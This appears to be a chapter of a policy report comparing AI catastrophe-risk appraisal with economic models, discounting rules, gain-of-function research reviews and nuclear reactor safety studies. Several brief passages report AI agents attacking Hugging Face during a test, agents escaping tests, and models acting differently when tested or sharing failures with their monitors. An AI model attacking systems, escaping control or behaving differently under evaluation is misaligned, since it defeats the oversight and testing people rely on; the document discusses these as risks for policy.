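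People learn from each year that passes without a disaster. In the main example, they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a disaster will come at some point, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. Their estimate should fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt the technology first, and more dangerous sectors should follow as the estimate falls.

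Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is larger than its output. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. This contradicts the common assumption that larger benefits are always a reason to hurry. If the possible damage is smaller than the output, however, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

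In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The government could correct this with a tax that differs by sector, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. The two economists saw this as support for the EU's approach of placing stricter rules on high-risk uses.

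The case for waiting depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people discover problems mainly by using it, a government should allow early trials in a few areas, because it would learn little from a general delay. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledged this and added that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Restrictions can also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after the prospect of wider product liability arose.

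Years without signs of danger may also be less reassuring for AI than in the model. In the model, a hidden danger is equally likely to appear each year, so each quiet year is equally good evidence of safety. If only much more capable systems could cause a disaster, 20 quiet years with weaker systems would be weak evidence that the next year will be safe. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and no customer had adopted them.

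### Losses without a limit

All of these calculations put a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. Without one, the expected loss can be infinite. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance of losing £1 trillion, and each tenfold larger loss is a twentieth as likely. The expected losses are £10 billion, £5 billion, £2.5 billion and so on, which add up to £20 billion. If each tenfold larger loss is instead a fifth as likely, the expected losses are £10 billion, £20 billion, £40 billion and so on, and their total has no limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

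The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that fat tails arise when people have little data about extremes, because they are then uncertain about how wide the range of outcomes is. Combined with the common economic assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, this implies that society should give up an unlimited amount today to protect itself against the worst outcomes, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. He took it to show that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on how the analyst treats the extremes, about which there is the least evidence, and did not conclude that governments should spend everything they have on the climate.

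William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and people must regard the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. If they did, they would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of it, but people accept small risks of death every day for modest gains. Nordhaus also argued that society can learn as the climate changes and change course before the worst happens.

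His first reply works equally well for AI. Anyone who accepts an official value of preventing a fatality has already set a limit, £134 trillion in the British example. Weitzman himself used the value of life to keep his result finite, but pointed out that it then depends heavily on the value chosen. The second reply is weaker for AI, because warming takes decades, while an AI system that escaped human control might leave people much less time to react.

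### What official guidance allows

British and American guidance on cost-benefit analysis does not stop officials from making such calculations, but Britain's standard allowance for catastrophe has a different purpose. It is part of the 3.5% discount rate, which has three components: 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will probably be richer in future, and 1% for what HM Treasury calls catastrophic risk. That 1% covers unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project, and includes a small premium because most projects bring the greatest benefits when the economy is doing well.

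The 1% allowance for catastrophe reduces the value of a benefit 30 years away by about a quarter. This makes sense for a bridge, because a catastrophe might destroy it or leave nobody to use it. But the allowance stays the same even when the policy being appraised would make catastrophe less likely. If a policy permanently lowered the allowance by a tenth of a percentage point, a permanent stream of benefits would be worth about 3% more today. Across the whole economy that would be an enormous gain, but officials who apply only the standard rate would miss it. To count it, they have to estimate the policy's effect on the risk separately and add it to the benefits.

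Freeman and Groom criticised the allowance for combining extinction, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete "in unspecified quantities". They recommended a standard discount rate of 3%, and 1.5% for projects that protect society against severe shocks such as pandemics and the largest terrorist attacks. These projects bring their greatest benefits when people are worst off. Measures against an AI catastrophe could qualify for the same reason. A benefit of £1 billion in 20 years would then count as £742 million today, compared with £503 million at the current rate.

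Freeman and Groom also thought standard discount rates were unsuitable for projects large enough to change the growth of the whole economy, and wanted officials to model the effects on people's welfare directly, as Jones did. For irreversible environmental losses, they preferred methods that put a value on keeping options open, which is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for waiting. These are the reviewers' recommendations, not Treasury policy.

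In the United States, OMB's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The Biden administration revised it in November 2023, lowering the main discount rate to 2% and allowing agencies to give extra weight to avoiding risk. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke that revision and restore the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. A lower rate gives more weight to catastrophes that may be years away. At 2%, the lives in Shulman and Thornley's calculation would be worth about $1.04 trillion instead of $646 billion.

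The 2003 version still lets agencies account for catastrophe. OMB tells them to base their analysis on expected values, which include unlikely disasters in proportion to their probability. For rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, agencies should also analyse the main uncertainties formally, using probabilities. When important benefits or costs have no monetary value, OMB asks for a break-even analysis. OMB would therefore expect an agency proposing a major rule for frontier AI to make much the same calculation as in the British example.

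## How governments have judged other dangerous technologies

Governments had to judge the risk of rare disasters long before AI. Since the 1970s they have commissioned large studies of reactor accidents and of laboratory experiments that could start a pandemic. In both fields, analysts found it much easier to rank hazards than to estimate how likely a disaster was. American officials tried to weigh the risks of pathogen research against its benefits, while nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States set limits on risk.

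### A pause on pathogen experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is routine, but some experiments make a virus more contagious or more deadly. The dispute over these experiments began when two laboratories showed that a few engineered mutations let H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals through the air. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work in 2012. In October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

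The government used the pause to review the risks and benefits. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract for an assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, had set out what the assessment should cover in a framework it approved unanimously (NSABB, 2015). Meyer and Casagrande (2016) report in *Additional Interview Data* that Gryphon's analysts took eight months and interviewed 86 researchers, officials and industry representatives.

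### How Gryphon estimated the risk

Gryphon's lead investigator summarised the method in Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. For laboratory accidents, the analysts multiplied three quantities:

risk = chance of an infection outside the laboratory's containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak

They estimated the chance of an infection with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the equipment failures and human mistakes that could cause it. They took the other two quantities from computer models of how diseases spread.

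Human error turned out to matter most, but hardly anyone had measured it in biology laboratories. Gryphon therefore used error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power, according to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but the analysts could provide only relative risks. These were more reliable because an error that affected both sides of a comparison largely cancelled out.

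| Virus | Containment level | Chance of a laboratory infection, relative to seasonal flu |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 2 | 1 |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43 (mostly infections of birds) |
| Pandemic flu | 3 | 0.10 |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 |

Workers at level 3 have more protection, including for their breathing, so a more dangerous virus can be less likely to infect them.

Gryphon did attempt a rough absolute figure for seasonal flu. It estimated that 2% of laboratory infections would start a local outbreak and that 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic, or 0.4% overall. The analysts knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years, but supposed that three had gone unnoticed. That gives

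3/20 × 0.4% = 0.06% a year

or one pandemic in about 1,700 years, within the range of 750 to 5,000 years that Gryphon reported. If there had been 30 unnoticed infections instead of three, the answer would be 170 years.

The relative figures also depended on which natural virus the analysts compared the modified ones with. They first used the 1918 pandemic flu, reasoning that the government allowed research on it and so must find its risk acceptable. In that draft, making a pandemic flu virus more transmissible added little to the risk. They then accounted for the fact that many people have some immunity to the 1918 virus because they caught a related one in 2009. This made the 1957 pandemic virus the more dangerous of the two, with a tenth of the death rate but more than 100 times as many cases. It also reversed the finding about transmissibility, because a modified 1918 virus could now be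 much worse than the original.

### Benefits without a number

To assess the benefits, Gryphon's analysts collected every argument they could find for and against the research, questioned the people who made them, and asked whether safer methods could achieve the same results. They found some benefits that only gain-of-function work could provide, such as flu strains that grow well enough for vaccine production. They did not estimate how likely any benefit was or how many lives it might save.

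NSABB's working group praised the assessment as thorough, but NSABB (2016) concluded in a draft report that the missing probabilities made it impossible to compare a proposed project's risks and benefits directly. It would have liked some attempt at quantification, but accepted that Gryphon may have done the best it could with the tools available. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* offers an explanation: analysts can list the steps from a laboratory accident to a pandemic and estimate each one, but they cannot do the same for a discovery that nobody has made. Official documents on AI, by contrast, usually give figures for the benefits and not for the risks.

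Casagrande told a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences that relative risks could show whether a laboratory needed more safety measures, "but not if risks are worth the benefit overall". In his example, altering a seasonal flu virus to evade people's immunity would make an escape two to three times as likely and a pandemic ten times as deadly, multiplying the risk by 20 to 30. An official could not say whether that was too much, because nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable. Casagrande thought much of the dispute came from this disagreement.

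One critic tried to supply the missing total. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, considered a bird flu virus that spreads through the air between people. He combined Gryphon's numbers with his own assumption that a pandemic would infect a quarter of the world and kill 5% of those infected, or about 91 million people. The chance that one laboratory would start such a pandemic in a given year was 1.8 in 10 million, which sounds negligible, but the expected loss was

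0.00000018 × 91 million = 16.4 deaths per laboratory per year

Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year, and he wanted work with such viruses banned. He also complained that Gryphon gave no sources for many of its figures and ignored records of accidents with other pathogens.

The estimate of 16.4 deaths is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. At a death rate of 0.5% it would be 1.6, and at the 60% recorded for people who caught H5N1 from birds it would be nearly 200. The estimate also isn't enough to justify a ban, because Klotz left out the benefits of the research. Flu kills up to 500,000 people a year, so the research would save lives on balance if each laboratory's yearly work prevented more than one in 30,000 of those deaths. It might not prevent that many, but neither Klotz nor Gryphon had estimated how many it would.

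### From case-by-case review to a ban

With no overall total of risks and benefits to rely on, the draft recommendations in NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) limited extra review before funding to experiments that could create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Reviewers would judge each proposal separately. The draft also said that some studies should not go ahead at all because their benefits did not justify the risks. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* calls this definition a significant advance because it depended on what an experiment might produce rather than on a list of viruses. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December.

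The Biden administration broadened the rules in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and his administration's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made the ban permanent. The policy states that in some "clear cases" the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks, but the administration published no calculation to support this. Agencies may not fund research likely to produce any of seven results, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a revived extinct one, if it could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce such a result needs a risk-benefit assessment and a review by an independent body, which checks that the research will stay outside the banned category.

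Officials still allowed for benefits, saying in a footnote to the definition of banned research that its possible contribution to medical treatments should be weighed against the possible harm. Their definition of potential danger also excludes results that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". An experiment with a one-in-10,000 chance of creating a pandemic virus could therefore escape review, even though the policy was written to prevent catastrophe.

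CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the U.S. policy on gain-of-function research was due to take effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Some scientists who wanted tighter rules also worried that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The ban doesn't cover designing a pathogen purely on a computer, except when foreign countries or institutions of concern are involved. Instead, the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor advances that combine biology and AI.

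### The Reactor Safety Study

The error rates that Gryphon borrowed came partly from a field that nuclear engineers had developed forty years earlier. The US Atomic Energy Commission then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1972 it asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. He and about 60 others spent three years on the *Reactor Safety Study*. By the time it came out in 1975, Congress had moved regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

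Rasmussen's team examined two reactors in detail. They started from events such as a burst pipe, listed the safety systems that should respond, and estimated how often each would fail. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the two happen together once in 100,000 years. The hard part is knowing whether failures are independent. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if their faults are unrelated. But if a tenth of the failures come from something that stops both pumps, such as a flood, both will fail about one time in 1,000.

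The team put the chance that a reactor core would melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. According to the study's summary, 100 American reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer.

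The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that their uncertainty had been greatly understated. It found the calculations hard to follow, the data on human behaviour and on failures with a shared cause thin, and the summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of total risk as reliable.

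Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as larger dangers than the burst pipes that regulators had concentrated on. Lewis's group had praised this part of the work and urged the NRC to use the method more. Including Three Mile Island, at least five power reactors have melted down since then in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. That doesn't prove the original figure wrong, since four of the five were outside the United States and some had very different designs. But three were at Fukushima in Japan, where a single tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors at once. Lewis's group had thought the data covered this kind of shared failure poorly.

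### Limits on risk

After Three Mile Island, regulators asked how safe nuclear power had to be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals in a 1986 policy statement and later added figures for core damage and large releases as guidelines for meeting those goals. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave its answer in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992).

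| Regulator | What the figure covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Most that a worker should face of being killed | 1 in 1,000 |
| Britain | Most that a member of the public should face from any large industrial site | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain | The same, from a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 |
| Britain | Level that is broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US | Death of a nearby resident soon after an accident | 1 in 2,000,000 |
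| US | Death of a nearby resident from cancer caused by the plant | 1 in 500,000 |
| US | Serious damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 |
| US | Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its figures for deaths on the principle that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face from accidents and cancer. These figures are goals rather than legal limits on individual plants.

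A limit on risk can rule out a project even when its benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose a power station would bring £10 billion in benefits but expose its closest neighbours to a one-in-5,000 chance of death each year. If only a few hundred people lived nearby, the benefits would easily exceed the expected harm, and a government that weighed the two would approve the station. Under the British limit, the government would have to make the station safer or refuse it, however large the benefits. This protects people who bear much of the risk but receive little of the benefit. But passing the limit doesn't show that a station is worth having, because a safe station that nobody needed would also pass.

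Regulators that set limits on risk still consider benefits. The Health and Safety Executive explained that people tolerate risks they don't regard as negligible to secure certain benefits. Between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, operators must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, an operator must spend £10 million on a device that prevents £4 million of expected harm, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the expense.

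British law also requires a separate decision on whether the benefits of a new kind of activity involving radiation justify the damage it may do to health. In 2010 the energy secretary made that decision for two reactor designs. Ministers have never had to make an equivalent legal decision about a kind of AI.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. Spread evenly over those years, that is about one in 2,600 a year for each person, which on a rough comparison is nearly four times the British limit for a large industrial site. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% comes to about one in 20,500 a year, which is within that limit but about five times the figure for a new nuclear station. Ministers who applied the industrial limit to AI would have to reject the risk if they accepted the experts' estimate, or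 keep reducing it until further measures cost far more than they were worth if they accepted the superforecasters' estimate. Either result would be stricter than current policy. However, the limits were meant for accidents that kill a few people at a time, not for extinction.

### Procedures that carry over to AI

Governments could draw on both precedents for procedures that would let outsiders check their judgment, though neither provides a reliable way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

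Officials who lack data can collect probabilities from experts in a structured way. For a 1990 study of five nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission trained specialists to express uncertainty as probabilities, gave them the same evidence, questioned them separately and recorded their reasons. Some later studies also test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The closest counterpart for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which began in 2025. Its experts answer precise questions and explain their answers, but they have mostly compared slow and rapid progress rather than different policies. A government choosing between two rules would need to ask how likely a given disaster is under each.

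With a stated limit, ministers would know what to do with the answers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to setting one. Companies that sign it must define in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The American ban on pathogen research similarly depends on what a pathogen could do, which is easier to test than the probability of a disaster. But under the code each company chooses its own limit, whereas nuclear operators don't decide how much risk their neighbours should bear.

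The people who check the limit should not work for the ministry that promotes the technology. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission for this reason. The review of pathogen research was less independent because NIH paid for an assessment of work that it also funded. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to review AI risks, and its directors were willing to send the prime minister an alarming letter. But it is part of DSIT, which is also responsible for increasing AI use. The auditors that American companies agreed to hire in December 2026 are independent of government, but the companies they audit will pay them.

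Publishing the assumptions behind a judgment lets others correct it. Klotz could recalculate Gryphon's result within a month because he had its probabilities, and he could say which ones he doubted. Australia's Productivity Commission showed every step behind its A$116 billion estimate of AI's benefits. None of the governments in the seven cases has done the same for the risk of catastrophe. An official estimate could leave out details that would help an attacker and still state the assumed chance of an accident, the chance that people fail to contain it, and the resulting damage.

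Governments also need to list the events that would make them revisit an assessment. Under the American policy on pathogens, researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, and the White House must review the policy at least every four years. The EU code requires companies to update their risk reports when they have reason to think their earlier justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. These reports cover individual models, not a government's view of the technology. Ministers could commit to a new assessment if, for example, agents escaped from a test again or a model's performance on dangerous tasks doubled.

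Finally, someone has to score the forecasts. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

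Todd's comparison gives officials a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a good record on common events is little evidence of skill with rare ones. The NRC has partly solved this problem by learning from near misses. Since 1979 it has estimated how close each serious reactor incident came to damaging the core. Governments could score AI incidents in the same way if companies had to report them, a requirement British ministers were considering in October 2026. Governments could also score their own predictions of growth and savings if they gave a date and a way to measure the result.

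### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Nuclear engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail. A reactor also keeps much the same design for decades, so a study that takes three years is still useful when it comes out. At the pace the AI Security Institute measured in early 2026, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own would grow about threefold during an eight-month study like Gryphon's and about 150-fold during a three-year study like Rasmussen's. Assessments of AI therefore have to be quicker, rougher and more frequent.

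Some AI models, unlike a pump, behave differently when they are being tested, so a long series of successful tests is weaker evidence of safety for them than for a pump. Engineers can also reduce the chance that a reactor's backup systems fail together by separating them with walls and distance, but if a company uses copies of one model to do the work and to check it, both may fail for the same reason.

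Viruses are a closer match to AI than reactors are in one respect, since they can copy themselves and spread after an accident. But Gryphon could compare modified viruses with the natural ones that caused the pandemics of 1918 and 1957, whereas no AI system has caused a catastrophe that could serve as a benchmark. Any estimate of AI's total risk is therefore less certain than the two estimates that reviewers criticised in 1978 and 2016. The narrower comparisons that worked best in those studies are still possible for AI. Testers can run the same model thousands of times with different safeguards and count how often it gets past each one, although they would have to repeat the tests for each new model.
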